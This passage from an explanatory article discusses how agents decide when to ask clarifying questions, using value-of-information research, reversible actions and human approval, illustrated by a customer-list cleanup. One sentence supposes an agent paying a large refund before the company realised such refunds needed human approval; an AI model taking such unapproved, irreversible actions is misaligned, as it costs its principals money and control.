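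Dong and colleagues tested their method on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and online shopping. It did at least as well as the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. One of these alternatives asked a question whenever confidence fell below a fixed threshold, regardless of how serious a mistake would be. But the method takes its probabilities from the model. If the model almost always interprets "clean up" as removing duplicates, it will probably report too much confidence in A, and that error will carry over into the calculation.

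The method also has to include B among the interpretations it considers. The agent in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) keeps a list of possible interpretations with a probability for each, and writes its questions from that list. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) states that information has no positive value if it would not change what an agent believes, what it may do, or how good its options look. If B is missing from the list, a question about B therefore appears to have no value. Independent first readings can add B to the list, which is probably their most useful contribution. A team may also need to ask because the answer changes what it is allowed to do. Even a team that is sure of A may need the manager's permission before it deletes anything.

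### When nobody can answer

If the manager is travelling until Friday, the team can make a wrong guess easier to undo. At a confidence of 0.66, acting on A is better than spending half an hour on a question if a mistake would take less than about an hour and a half to undo. The team can get closer to that by working on a copy of the list and keeping the original of every merged record. It can also mark lapsed customers instead of deleting them, so the manager can switch to reading B with little extra work. If she can undo the mistake in one hour, the expected loss falls from 6.8 hours to 0.34.

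Krentsel and colleagues recommend a similar approach to software built by agents. They propose limiting the damage the software can do, watching how it behaves in use, and revising the requirements when people reject the results. They argue that people often discover what they want only when they see something happen. For example, a company might realise that large refunds need human approval only after an agent has paid the first four-figure one.

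That example also includes a step that may be irreversible, because the company may not get the refund back. The customer-list team can restore a deleted record but can't unsend a launch email. It should prepare the list, tell the manager which interpretation it chose and what it left unchanged, and let her send the email.
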